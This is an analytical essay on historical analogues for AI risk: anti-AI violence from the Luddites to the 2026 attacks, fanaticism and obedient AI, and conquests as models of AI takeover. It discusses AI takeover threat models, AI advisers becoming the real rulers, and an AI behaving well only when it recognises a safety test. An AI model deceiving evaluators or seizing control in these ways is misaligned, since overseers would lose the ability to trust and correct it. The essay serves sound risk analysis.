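Almost all opposition to AI is peaceful, but two attacks in the United States in April 2026 raised the question of whether it will stay that way. On 6 April someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Four days later someone attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Neither attack killed anyone. According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), police had made no arrest in the first case by late October, and the man accused of the second attack has pleaded not guilty.

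Terrorism researchers use earlier violence against technology to judge whether AI companies, their staff and data centres face more of it. One such study, which Exame summarised, is Riley McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. McCabe concludes that opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism, but he found no organisation behind the attacks and no sign that the attackers were influencing one another.

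### Three conditions for violence

An analysis from April 2026, which Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cites, goes further and looks for a pattern in past campaigns. Its main cases are:

- the Luddites, English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811
- the Earth Liberation Front, whose members burned property in the 1990s and 2000s to defend the environment
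- the Animal Liberation Front, which attacked university researchers over experiments on animals
- Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", an American who killed three people and injured 23 with bombs over 17 years

The analysis finds the same three conditions in each case. People believed that a technology was seriously harming them or something they cared about, and that no institution would remedy the harm. They could also see particular people or places to blame.

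The third condition is less straightforward with AI. When software refuses someone's benefits claim, its designers may have built it months earlier without knowing that the claimant existed. The analysis calls this an "accountability gap" and argues that anger then shifts to whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or a local councillor. Both an obvious culprit and the lack of one therefore make violence more likely. The theory would be impossible to refute if the analysis didn't also say that the risk should fall when somebody is legally answerable for the decision and there is a practical way to appeal against it.

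The analysis states that its theoretical framework has not been tested on a representative set of cases and does not predict whether or when attacks will happen. Hundreds of millions of people have some grievance about AI, but fewer than a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over it, so the analysis treats grievance as necessary but not sufficient for violence.

Even that more modest claim has to be checked against cases where the conditions were present but little violence followed. The campaigns against nuclear power and nuclear weapons are good candidates. Many of their supporters feared a catastrophe and thought governments were ignoring them, yet McCabe notes that these movements stayed mostly peaceful, apart from some damage to property.

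Kaczynski fits the second condition only trivially. He wanted to end industrial society, and no court or parliament could have granted that. Anyone whose demands are extreme enough will find every institution closed, so in such cases the condition is met more because of the demand than because of the institutions.

Surveys don't fill the gap. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. But very few people who tell pollsters that violence can be justified ever commit it, and the association doesn't show that the fear came first.

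### The Luddites

People now use "Luddite" as an insult for anyone who dislikes new technology, but the original Luddites worked with machines all their lives. They were skilled knitters, weavers and cloth finishers in the Midlands and the north of England, and many had served a seven-year apprenticeship. In the early 1800s, new machines and new ways of using old ones let employers replace skilled workers with cheaper, untrained ones who made worse cloth. War with France had damaged trade and pushed up food prices, so losing work could mean going hungry.

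The Lowy Institute points out that the Luddites sought negotiation, regulation and protection, and that some turned to machine-breaking only after repeated failure, as a form of "collective bargaining by riot". Ordinary bargaining was difficult because Parliament had banned trade unions. In March 1811 a group of knitters broke 63 knitting frames at Arnold, near Nottingham, and workers elsewhere copied them. Local groups usually wrote to an employer first, in the name of a mythical General Ludd, and attacked only if he refused their terms. They wanted better piece rates and particular machines to be introduced gradually, and they mostly spared employers who kept to the customary terms.

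The violence extended from machines to people. Defenders of a Yorkshire mill shot and killed attackers in April 1812, and later that month Luddites murdered William Horsfall, who owned another mill.

The government made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent 12,000 troops. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Blood in the datacenter*, it also offered informers up to 40 times a year's wages, but for a long time nobody accepted. Spies also failed, because the men in each group had known one another for years and would not trust a stranger. A crackdown in Yorkshire eventually worked, after a magistrate had people seized and questioned for days until a few gave names. Courts at York tried about 60 people in January 1813, and 17 were hanged.

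Parliament came close to trying something else with a bill of 1812 that would have made employers publish their wage rates and restricted the shoddiest goods. The House of Commons passed it, but the House of Lords rejected it. Goedecke thinks even a token compromise of this kind would have done much to calm the unrest. He may be right, since some employers who paid their workers an unrequested bonus kept their machines intact. But nobody tried compromise on a large scale, and the raids died down after repression, so the case cannot show that reform would have ended them.

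### Goedecke's argument about local leverage

Some of AI's opponents now proudly call themselves Luddites. Goedecke read several of the sympathetic histories that inspire them and concluded that the Luddites are a poor model, because their strength was local in three ways. The men in each group worked in the same trade and district and already knew each other. The employers they blamed lived nearby. And a victory in just one town was worthwhile, because a knitter whose employer agreed not to use a machine kept his job, at least for a while.

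People who fear for their jobs because of AI may share nothing except that fear. The companies that build the models are mostly in San Francisco. A town that keeps out a data centre does not protect its workers, because AI running in a data centre on the other side of the world can replace them just as easily.

This argument is convincing about jobs, and even more so about extinction, but it doesn't cover every objection to AI. Residents near the proposed site in Indianapolis worried about water, electricity and pollution, and their problem is solved if the company builds somewhere else. On these issues opponents have the kind of leverage the Luddites had, and they have used it lawfully. By one count, American data centre projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed between March and June 2025.

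Goedecke also compares the Luddites' targets with data centres, but the employer who buys the technology is a closer match. The Luddites did not target the engineers who designed knitting frames. A hospital or film studio that decides to use AI is a local employer, as the Luddites' targets were, and its staff can bargain with it. Hollywood's screenwriters won contractual limits on the use of AI in 2023 after striking for nearly five months, whereas the law barred the Luddites from striking. Like the knitters, the screenwriters will have leverage only as long as employers need them.

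### Cells and lone attackers

The four campaigns in the April analysis had very different kinds of organisation behind them. The table compares three types.

| | Luddites | environmental and animal-rights cells | Kaczynski |
|---|---|---|---|
| organisation | trade communities, each in its own district | small secret groups sharing a name | one man |
| recruitment | workmates and neighbours | friends from activist circles; strangers could adopt the name | none |
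| demands | pay rates, limits on certain machines | an end to a practice, such as animal experiments | the end of industrial society |
| capacity to negotiate | a group could settle with a local employer | no cell could promise that the others would stop | one person could keep a promise, but nobody could meet the main demand |
| response to policing | spies failed; mass detention worked | informers helped to break up cells | evaded the police for 17 years, until his brother recognised his writing |

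In *Stop the Machines* (2025), Mauro Lubrano studies the people who came after Kaczynski. He describes anti-technology extremism as a flexible set of ideas with no single organisation. Its adherents see technology as one vast machine that has absorbed human beings and that nobody can reform, so they want to destroy it. They believe a collapse is approaching and hope to hasten it. They act alone or in small groups without leaders.

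Violent opposition to technology is found in three camps that are otherwise hostile to one another, all influenced by Kaczynski's writings. Insurrectionary anarchists think a technological elite is building a prison society. Eco-extremists want revenge on behalf of nature and don't expect a better future. Eco-fascists believe that technology cuts a supposedly pure white race off from its land.

Lubrano sees a similar lack of central direction in recent events. In *War Against Technology* (2026) he lists incidents in France, Germany, Italy and the United States between November 2025 and April 2026, most of them acts of sabotage for which anarchists claimed responsibility. He thinks it would be misleading to call them a coordinated campaign, because although there was some coordination, mostly separate people were converging on similar targets.

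Lubrano's *A Silent Escalation* (2026) describes a quiet rise over fifteen years in the number of people and groups with extremist views about technology, and an escalation of violence in recent years. The evidence that violence is increasing is thin. Lubrano himself points out that nobody has compiled a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and that researchers have often classified even Kaczynski under environmentalism. Europol reports that left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46 per cent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26 per cent in 2024 and 36 per cent in 2025, but those shares show no clear trend and include attacks that had nothing to do with technology. Some groups have also become much less active, including the eco-extremist network Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, which claimed 48 attacks after 2011.

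The man accused of attacking Altman's home doesn't fit the anti-technology current well. He allegedly wrote about AI's danger to human existence, a narrower concern than hatred of all modern technology. The Soufan Center (2026) reports that he had joined a group that wants to pause AI development until it is safe, and that the group distanced itself from the attack. Lubrano accepts that some attackers have no ties to any network or ideology. But if the category includes them, his account of what anti-technology extremists believe is little help in recognising the next attacker.

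### Which lessons transfer

People most often cite the Luddites to argue that governments should negotiate early. This lesson applies to groups that, like the Luddites, have specific demands and somebody to speak for them, such as a trade union or the neighbours of a planned data centre. It applies much less to secret cells. A laboratory that gave in to one animal-rights cell had no assurance that another would leave it alone.

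In 1995 Kaczynski offered to stop trying to kill people if a major newspaper published his manifesto. The Washington Post printed it, his brother recognised the ideas and the style, and the police arrested Kaczynski the following April. Publishing the manifesto helped because it exposed him, but it did nothing to resolve his grievance.

Lessons about policing transfer just as badly. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* credits the crackdown after 11 September 2001, and especially the FBI's Operation Backfire, with greatly reducing violent environmentalism in the United States. A former member of one cell secretly recorded his old comrades for investigators. That method works only against a cell whose members can betray one another. It would have been useless against Kaczynski, who had no accomplices, and it failed for a long time against the Luddites, whose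 neighbours supported them.

Family, friends and fellow campaigners are the people most likely to notice warning signs in a lone attacker. The man accused in the Altman case had posted regularly on the pause group's online forum, and months earlier he had reportedly suggested violence against chief executives in a podcast interview. Campaigners who hear such talk can report it, but they are less likely to if they expect the police to treat the whole group as suspects.

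McCabe adds a comparison with the African National Congress (ANC), which opposed apartheid in South Africa. After police shot protesters at Sharpeville in 1960 and the government banned the ANC, members concluded that peaceful politics had become impossible, and in 1961 they formed an armed wing. This is good evidence that closing political channels can turn a peaceful organisation to violence. But the ANC had leaders who could decide to take up arms and many members who would follow them, and AI's opponents have no comparable organisation. AI's opponents can also still pursue their aims through politics. American parties have taken up worries about AI and jobs, and data centres were an issue in the 2026 midterm elections.

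Threats are much more common than attacks. According to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, CNN reviewed more than 100 police reports and found dozens of threats against data centres and the officials who support them. Very few led to violence, but the threats frightened workers and officials and took up hundreds of hours of police time.

### Treating critics as a threat

Once researchers place AI's opponents in a tradition running from the Luddites to the Unabomber, others can use the comparison against law-abiding critics. This is a form of securitisation, which means treating an issue as a security threat and so justifying exceptional measures against it. The researchers themselves warn about this. Lubrano argues that treating lawful critics as extremists would confirm what extremists say about surveillance and control, and might drive more people towards extremism.

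The April analysis gives similar advice, citing research on anti-nuclear movements. Governments that talked to opponents early avoided the worst escalation, while repression produced more radical movements. In 1977, for example, police at Creys-Malville in France killed one protester and wounded more than 100, and parts of the movement then turned to sabotage. The comparison is suggestive, but some governments may have used force because their opponents were already more militant.

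Yet the analysis also recommends that security agencies track language about job displacement, accountability and lost status, whatever the speaker's ideology. Trade unions and members of parliament use this language every day. The analysis then discusses AI researchers who might turn to violence after losing faith in their employers, though it concedes that no such case exists. Its closest comparisons are Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who leaked documents but attacked nobody. A company could easily cite this discussion to justify watching employees who raise safety concerns.

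Monitoring people for their opinions would also work badly. Suppose that 20 million American adults fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and that ten of them would attack someone because of it. A system that flagged nine of those ten and only 1 per cent of the others would flag about 200,000 harmless people, or more than 22,000 for each potential attacker it found.

Governments and companies do not seem to be heeding the warning. According to Lubrano, the Trump administration's new counterterrorism strategy makes far-left terrorism a top priority. He objects that anti-technology violence also comes from the far right and from people with no clear politics, and that anarchist attacks in Europe seldom cause casualties. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* (2026) reports that major AI companies are hiring counterterrorism experts, and quotes Lubrano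 as saying "we're not off to a great start". Krištopaitytė (2026) claims that Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists. Firms have good reason to protect their staff after the April attacks, but a system that tracked activists for their views would be the kind of response the researchers warn against.

They propose to separate critics from terrorists by their attitude to violence, whatever they believe about technology. The Lowy Institute treats PauseAI and a similar group, Stop AI, as lawful expressions of genuine public concern. It also treats as lawful a movement that wants to dismantle the whole technological system by legal and non-violent means. McCabe suggests watching for open support for violence in organised groups, imitation of earlier attacks, and a spreading belief that protests and elections are useless. That belief is itself a common opinion,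 so it is more useful for judging the public mood than for identifying suspects.

Lubrano's own plan has four parts: collect better data, make infrastructure more resilient, protect the people at risk, and bring lawful critics into decisions about technology. The last part need not reward the attackers, since residents of Indianapolis were objecting to the data centre before anyone fired a shot. If a council refused to hear them afterwards, the gunman's actions would determine whose complaints it considered.

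## Political ideologies as analogues

Unlike Kaczynski, who could harm only the people his bombs reached, Hitler, Stalin and Mao had armies, secret police and millions of followers. People use this history in two opposite ways when they argue about AI. Some treat Nazism, Stalinism and Maoism as a warning about what people might do if they controlled powerful AI. Others compare the people who build or fear AI with revolutionaries, doomsday sects and eugenicists.

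### What fanaticism means

The fullest version of the first argument is a long essay on ideological fanaticism, written for people who worry about humanity's far future. It defines fanaticism by three traits:

- absolute certainty about facts and morals
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them"
- willingness to use any means, including extreme violence

Each trait is a matter of degree, and a movement is most dangerous when all three are strong. The essay uses the hypothetical example of a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi beliefs but would give them up if the evidence went against them. Strong moral conviction alone does not count as fanaticism. Martin Luther King held radical views for his time, but he sought allies of every race and rejected violence.

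Earlier writers mostly focused on totalitarianism, a system of government that tries to control almost all of private life. The essay starts with fanaticism because the beliefs came before the regimes. Hitler published his racial theories in *Mein Kampf* years before he took power. Lenin wrote in 1913, four years before his revolution, that Marxist doctrine "is omnipotent because it is true".

### Counting atrocities

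The essay's main historical evidence is a list of mass killings since 1800. It counts 116 that each killed more than 100,000 people, for a total of 266 million deaths. The ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths, and the essay describes fanaticism as a major cause of eight. Of the other two, it attributes the First World War mainly to rivalry between states and King Leopold's rule in the Congo mainly to greed.

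A second count covers only the largest events, which caused 253 million deaths. Fanatical actors were responsible for 69 per cent of these deaths and non-fanatical actors for 16 per cent, which leaves about 15 per cent in neither group. By type of government, totalitarian regimes were responsible for 60 per cent of the deaths, other authoritarian regimes for 30 per cent and democracies for less than 3 per cent.

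These figures depend on what counts as an atrocity. The essay includes only intentional killing, because its subject is what powerful people are willing to do on purpose. It therefore leaves out the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million people, and the famines of British India, which killed 25 to 30 million. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, on the evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. For three older cases with poor records, it also counts deaths from disease and hunger.

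The main result holds even if famines are counted differently. Including both the Chinese and Indian famines, and treating neither as fanatical, would lower the fanatical share from 69 to about 56 per cent.

It is harder to show that fanaticism caused the deaths. One critic argues that ideology had little control over events, and that just as many people would have died without it. Germany, for example, resented its treatment after the First World War and might have gone to war again under another ideology. This argument is reasonable for wars of conquest, but much less convincing for the Holocaust or Stalin's Great Purge, which are hard to explain by material interests. The critic accepts that ideology was to blame for the Purge.

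The count is also limited to atrocities and the fanatics involved in them, so it cannot show how often fanatics commit atrocities. The essay estimates, mostly from surveys about support for violence, that between 500 million and a billion people alive today hold fanatical views. Almost none of them will ever kill anyone. Unlike them, Hitler and Stalin each had a state to carry out their wishes.

### Why an obedient AI could be worse

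Much AI safety research aims at "intent alignment", which means making AI do what the people in charge of it want. The essay points out that intent alignment is no protection if those people are fanatics. An AI aligned with Stalin would have helped him run the Great Purge.

AI would also have made Stalin harder to remove. He depended on officials, informers and soldiers, any of whom might have turned against him, and eventually he died. AI could take over much of the surveillance, propaganda and policing that those people did. The essay suggests that a ruler might even escape death, through medicine that greatly extends life or a digital copy of his brain. Popular protest did not bring down the worst regimes of the last century, even though those regimes had no AI. Stalin and Mao died in power, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge.

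An AI that pursued unintended goals might kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to make people suffer. A fanatic might want his enemies to suffer for as long as possible. To find out how common that wish is, the essay's researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their criteria. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish the evil forever, and also said elsewhere in the survey that such suffering should last forever and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the share was 19 to 25 per cent.

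The survey shows that some people have the wish, but not that any of them would act on it. The researchers excluded almost two thirds of the people they asked, and respondents risked nothing by ticking a box about an imaginary hell.

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by having AI serve the wishes people would have if they knew more and had thought longer. The essay argues that this probably would not change a fanatic, who may see doubt as a sin and want above all to be more devout.

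Whether a disobedient AI would be better depends on why it disobeys. A system with decent principles that refused to help with a massacre would clearly be an improvement, and the essay recommends training models to refuse to help with coups. But a model that resists its owners on principle may also resist their attempts to correct it if its principles are bad. If it disobeys because its goals have gone wrong, the choice may be between extinction and permanent tyranny. People disagree about which is worse, and they can't settle that by studying past regimes.

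The totalitarian cases are good evidence that a tyrant does more harm when others carry out his orders, but weak evidence that AI would make tyranny permanent. Nazi rule lasted twelve years and Khmer Rouge rule less than four, so the claim about permanence has to rest on what AI could do.

### Ambition without fanaticism

Another objection is that people can kill on an enormous scale without a fanatical creed. The Mongols under Genghis Khan wanted an empire, and they tolerated the religions of the peoples they conquered. On this view the real danger is an imbalance of power, and preventing the rise of fanatics like Hitler would not stop conquerors like Genghis Khan.

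The essay's defenders reply that Genghis may have believed heaven had chosen him to rule. This is weak because a ruler can believe in his destiny without dividing humanity into good and evil. They argue more convincingly that a conqueror who wants land or tribute can be bought off and gains nothing by torturing people forever. That is a good reason to fear fanatics more than conquerors when the concern is extreme suffering, but it gives little reassurance about the risk of losing power permanently.

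They also cite the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States had no equal and wars between states were rare. But those years included the Rwandan genocide and the wars in Congo. Russia also kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the United States, a kind of check that a country with sole control of superintelligence might not face. Even a benevolent country could change its values later, when nobody else was strong enough to resist.

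### Indonesia, 1965–66

The killings in Indonesia are a harder case for the essay. In 1965 and 1966 the army and civilian militias killed between 500,000 and a million people, mostly real or suspected communists. The United States encouraged the killings and supplied intelligence. General Suharto came to power through the purge and ruled until 1998. An Indonesian doctoral student in sociology uses the case to argue that the danger comes from obvious zealots but can also come from people who see their own creed as reasonable and good for everyone, as American officials saw liberal democracy.

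The essay's defenders answer that fanatical anti-communism drove the killing, and that Washington betrayed its liberal principles by supporting it. Marxists often make the same excuse for Stalin. But the defenders argue that liberal democracies commit atrocities by evading their own safeguards, whereas Leninist parties deliberately abolish such safeguards. American officials had to hide what they were doing, and their government later released documents about it.

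That difference is real, but it does not fix the definition. If supporting a massacre is enough to make an official a fanatic, then we can attribute every massacre to fanaticism, whatever the official believed. The essay would need separate evidence that the Americans involved were certain of their cause and thought their enemies evil. Some of them probably just calculated that a communist Indonesia would be bad for the United States.

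The case suggests that moderate people can help cause an atrocity by equipping those who carry it out. A democratic government might likewise give a brutal ally access to a powerful AI system because they share an enemy. The case also shows how slow democratic self-correction can be. The documents came out decades too late to help the victims. A similar delay would be too long to stop a regime that had used AI to make itself permanent.

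### Dostoevsky's revolutionaries

The definition of fanaticism can also apply to people who work on AI. Someone who believes that AI will decide the fate of all future generations might conclude that almost any means are justified. The fanaticism essay concedes that effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research, could become fanatical.

*The Possessed Machines*, an anonymous work that circulated online in January 2026, uses Dostoevsky's novel *Demons* to make a similar charge. In the novel, a small revolutionary group brings disaster to a provincial town. The author, who claims to have worked at a leading AI company, likens people in the industry to several of the novel's characters.

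| Character | In the novel | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shigalyov | starts from unlimited freedom and derives unlimited despotism | people who would use one AI to stop all others |
| Kirillov | reasons his way to suicide | people who follow an argument wherever it leads |
| Stavrogin | can analyse any moral question but feels nothing | people who discuss extinction as calmly as revenue |
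| Shatov | wants to leave the group, which murders him | doubters who stay for their shares and friends |

The comparison with Shigalyov is the most specific. Some AI safety researchers have discussed a "pivotal act", such as using a safe AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. *The Possessed Machines* calls the result monstrous, because whoever controlled that AI would have power over everybody.

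*Problems with “The Possessed Machines”* replies that likening the argument for a pivotal act to Shigalyov's doesn't refute it. If the conclusion follows from the premises, a critic has to say which premise is false. Similarly, people who discuss extinction calmly may be numb, but their estimate of the risk could still be correct.

A defender of the comparison could argue that a plan to protect humanity that ends in despotism probably contains a mistake, just as a proof that ends with 1 = 0 must contain one even if nobody has found it yet. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the plan is wrong, because 1 = 0 is certainly false, while despotism might still be better than extinction. The plan does rest on a doubtful premise, that whoever controls the AI will use it only to stop dangerous projects. Stalin's career is a reason to doubt this premise, and the comparison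 with Dostoevsky provides no further reason.

A novel can't support a forecast, because the novelist chose how it would end. Dostoevsky did base Shatov's death on a real murder in Moscow in 1869, when the revolutionary Sergei Nechaev and his followers killed a student who had belonged to their group. But we can learn little about companies with thousands of employees from a handful of conspirators under a ruthless leader.

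*The Possessed Machines* also offers what it presents as first-hand evidence. Its author describes meetings in which everyone knew that a planned release was risky and nobody would stop it, and says that people in AI companies cannot even consider halting development. *Problems with "The Possessed Machines"* gives good reasons to distrust this account. The work had already begun to circulate when a notice appeared saying that an AI model had rewritten the text, and nothing in the work required inside knowledge. In online discussion, current and former employees of AI companies confirmed that the companies share much of their culture, but some said they held the supposedly unthinkable views themselves. By September 2026 the heads of several companies were publicly asking for a slowdown, though not for a complete halt.

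### Sects that expect the end of the world

The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, links AI "doomers" with a much older tradition of belief about the end of the world. It cites the historian Frederic Baumgartner's definition of millennialism as belief in a coming transformation of society that will change everything. Such beliefs have a terrible record as predictions. The American preacher William Miller convinced tens of thousands of people that Christ would return by October 1844. When Christ didn't return, some followers decided that the date had been right but that they had misunderstood what would happen then.

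Critics of AI safety can build a serious argument on this record. Members of small, like-minded communities tend to reinforce one another's beliefs, especially about events that nobody can yet observe. Those who have given up careers or friendships for the cause also have a strong motive not to notice when it fails. An outsider who cannot follow the technical arguments might reasonably discount such a group's confidence.

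But a group's resemblance to a sect doesn't show that its claims are false. Miller was wrong because his reading of the Bible gave him no information about 1844. Whether AI could escape human control depends on how AI systems behave, which people outside the group can study too. Baumgartner's definition would also cover anyone who had foreseen the Industrial Revolution. And it fits people who expect AI to bring paradise at least as well as those who expect it to kill everyone.

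A sect can falsely believe that the world is about to end without being dangerous. William Miller's followers mostly waited peacefully. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo also expected an apocalypse, but it killed a member who wanted to leave and in 1995 released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. The sects differed in how they treated dissenters and in whether their leaders had weapons and people willing to use them.

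### Eugenics and the TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the wish to build superintelligence to the eugenics movement, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In a 2024 paper they group seven overlapping movements under the acronym "TESCREAL": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most look forward to a future transformed by technology, and several have influenced leading AI companies.

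Some of the links are direct. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices survive along with the old hopes. Eugenicists ranked people by intelligence and expected the poor and disabled to suffer for the sake of a better future. Gebru and Torres argue that AI companies likewise promise to benefit humanity while they harm marginalised people and gather power for themselves, and that talk of "safety" helps the companies avoid accountability.

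An idea's origins do not show that it is wrong. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to measure discrimination. An inherited belief matters if people still act on it. If a company justified underpaying the workers who label its data by pointing to trillions of happy future people, a critic could object to that reasoning regardless of who first thought of it.

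The label also covers people who want opposite things, from those racing to build superintelligence to those who want a treaty banning it, so their shared intellectual origins can't explain why they disagree.

Gebru and Torres have a better argument that does not depend on history. Engineers test a product against a description of what it is supposed to do. A system meant to do everything has no such description, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres recommend building AI for defined tasks instead. Many of the safety researchers they criticise would agree with much of this.

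Eugenics did its worst damage when governments enforced it, because eugenicists without state backing could publish their views but not order sterilisations. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, and the Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1927.

### What present groups share with the past ones

Four organisational traits help to show whether a group could do what the Nazis or the Bolsheviks did: a doctrine that allows no rivals, punishment of dissent, command over armed force, and control of a state. However, no organisational trait can show that a group's beliefs about AI are false.

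| | Nazi, Soviet and Maoist regimes | AI safety groups | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| exclusive doctrine | one official creed | many shared beliefs, open disputes | many shared beliefs, open disputes |
| punishment of dissent | prison and death | social pressure | financial and social pressure |
| command over force | armies and secret police | none | no armed forces, but models that can attack computers |
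| control of a state | complete | none | lobbying, no control |

In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that they risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI dropped the terms after the reports. The terms were a serious attempt to discourage criticism, though employees could still resign and speak, as some did.

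Violence is documented only at the margins of AI safety. American prosecutors have charged people associated with the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the rationalist community, in connection with two killings in January 2025. The group resembles Nechaev's circle much more closely than an AI company does, but it is poor evidence about the community it left.

Some current governments have all four traits. The fanaticism essay classes three as clearly fanatical: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan under the Taliban. Together they have about 2 per cent of the world's population and 0.5 per cent of its economic output, and none is a leader in AI. The essay describes China as authoritarian but far more pragmatic than it was under Mao.

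The essay's worst case therefore requires fanatics to obtain an advanced AI system in one of three ways. They could steal one, as Soviet spies stole designs for the atomic bomb. They could take over a country that already has one, as the Nazis took over an advanced industrial democracy. Or a small group could use AI to do the work of an army and a police force, so that it would not need a state. The first two have happened with earlier technologies and governments. The regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao offer no precedent for the third, because each needed millions of people to obey.

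## Conquest and colonisation as analogues for AI takeover

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and within two and a half years he had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. People who fear losing control to AI cite conquests like his, with AI in the role of the invader, because these conquests suggest that a takeover can start without a state or a large army.

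### Thirteen risks and their precedents

An economist's essay from January 2026, written with extensive help from AI models, collects comparisons of this kind. It describes thirteen risks from superintelligence and gives several precedents for each. The table lists one per risk.

| Risk | One of the precedents |
|---|---|
| a stronger agent takes control | the British colonisation of Australia |
| power is useful for almost any goal | revolutionaries who seize the army, police and press first |
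| a hired force turns on its employer | the Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' infantry |
| a system pursues a measure and not its purpose | Chinese suppliers who added melamine to milk to pass protein tests |
| events move too fast for people to intervene | a trading firm's loss of $440 million in 45 minutes |
| a system changes what people want | a fungus that controls the behaviour of ants |
| competition punishes caution | doping in sport |
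| production depends on suffering | forced rubber collection in the Congo Free State |
| developers profit while others bear the risk | leaded petrol |
| leaders knowingly risk disaster | the mobilisations of July 1914 |
| tests reward deception | Volkswagen's emissions software |
| a system becomes too important to switch off | banks that governments dare not let fail |
| goals drift over time | Harvard, founded to train Puritan ministers |

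In each pairing, the essay states a risk in general terms, describes a case where something similar happened, and identifies which party corresponds to the AI. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that could tell when a car was undergoing an emissions test and kept emissions low only then. An AI that could recognise a safety test might likewise behave well only during the test. This is one of the better pairings because the essay identifies a cause that could also be present in AI, namely that somebody rewards a system for passing a test the system can tell from ordinary use. The main difference is that Volkswagen's engineers meant to cheat, whereas an AI would have to learn to cheat in training.

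The entry on Australia covers causes in less detail. A society with stronger technology and organisation met small, dispersed Aboriginal communities, took their land, and treated their values and institutions as negligible. The essay argues that a superintelligence could gradually take control of key resources in the same way, until human wishes had no political influence.

Australian history shows how much harm indifference can do. The British arrived in 1788 with little more than a thousand people, mostly convicts and their guards, to found a penal colony. Later settlers wanted grazing land. When John Batman tried to buy land near present-day Melbourne from Aboriginal elders in 1835, the governor declared the deal void because he held that the land already belonged to the Crown.

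Settlers' treatment of Aboriginal communities also depended on whether they needed Aboriginal workers. In much of the south, sheep farmers had little use for them and drove communities off the land. Many cattle stations in the north relied on Aboriginal workers, and communities there were more often able to stay on their own country, though under harsh conditions and for little or no pay. AI systems still need people to run power stations and make chips, so humanity's position is closer to that of the northern communities. If machines could do all of this work, it would become more like that of the southern communities.

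The analogy between AI takeover and the colonisation of Australia depends on the assumption that an AI would have goals that conflict with human interests. The settlers wanted land, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have such goals, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is over this question. Developers also train their AI systems and can test them before release, whereas Aboriginal Australians had no part in forming the settlers' aims.

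The Janissaries are a closer match for AI training, because the sultans deliberately tried to make them loyal. They took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam, raised them in barracks and made them the sultan's legal slaves, so that they would have no competing loyalty to a family or estate. For generations this produced a disciplined infantry. But the corps later mutinied over pay, killed Sultan Osman II in 1622 and blocked military reforms, until Mahmud II destroyed it in 1826. The essay concludes that the safeguards backfired by making the soldiers dependent on their own corps.

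However, the sultans had relaxed these safeguards before Osman's death. By the late sixteenth century Janissaries were marrying, practising trades and enrolling their sons. The original system was never perfect, as there had been a mutiny as early as 1446. But the case can also support nearly the opposite lesson, that careful selection and training worked fairly well for as long as rulers kept them up. The essay doesn't consider this explanation.

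One reader objected that the essay collects cases where defences failed and leaves out the many where they held. Most governments, for example, are not controlled by their own guards. The author agreed. The essay also presents as fact a story about a Soviet factory that met its quota by making a few huge, unusable nails. Another reader traced the story to a 1954 cartoon in a satirical magazine.

These faults matter little if the precedents are used only to answer someone who thinks the risks are pure fantasy, but they would matter in a forecast. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* describes the first use, with the example of citing cigarettes to someone who doubts that any technology could do more harm than good.

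### Kokotajlo's argument from three conquests

In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, responded to people who thought that nobody could take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined. He compared three conquerors who had far less power than that.

| | Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
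| target | Aztec Empire, 1519–21 | Inca Empire, from 1532 | ports around the Indian Ocean, 1506–13 |
| own force | about 500 at the landing | 168 | usually about 1,000 |
| weapons | steel, horses and guns, all new to the region | the same | better ships, armour and cannon, but sometimes fewer guns than the enemy |
| epidemic | during the war | before and during the war | none |
| local allies | yes | yes | yes |

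Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly despite four handicaps:

- It has a tiny share of the world's resources.
- Its technology and cunning are better than its opponents', but not by much.
- It knows very little about the place when it starts.
- Its members are fighting among themselves.

Cortés's expedition was itself illegal, and he had to defeat a larger Spanish force that came to arrest him.

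The argument implies that an AI takeover might not require miraculous new machines. Kokotajlo thinks better software for drones, hacking, intelligence analysis and propaganda could be enough. He also suggests that the conflict might be between two groups of people, one with AI advisers. That group could win and then find that its advisers had become the real rulers. Even a world full of well-controlled AI systems might be in danger from one that was somewhat better than the rest.

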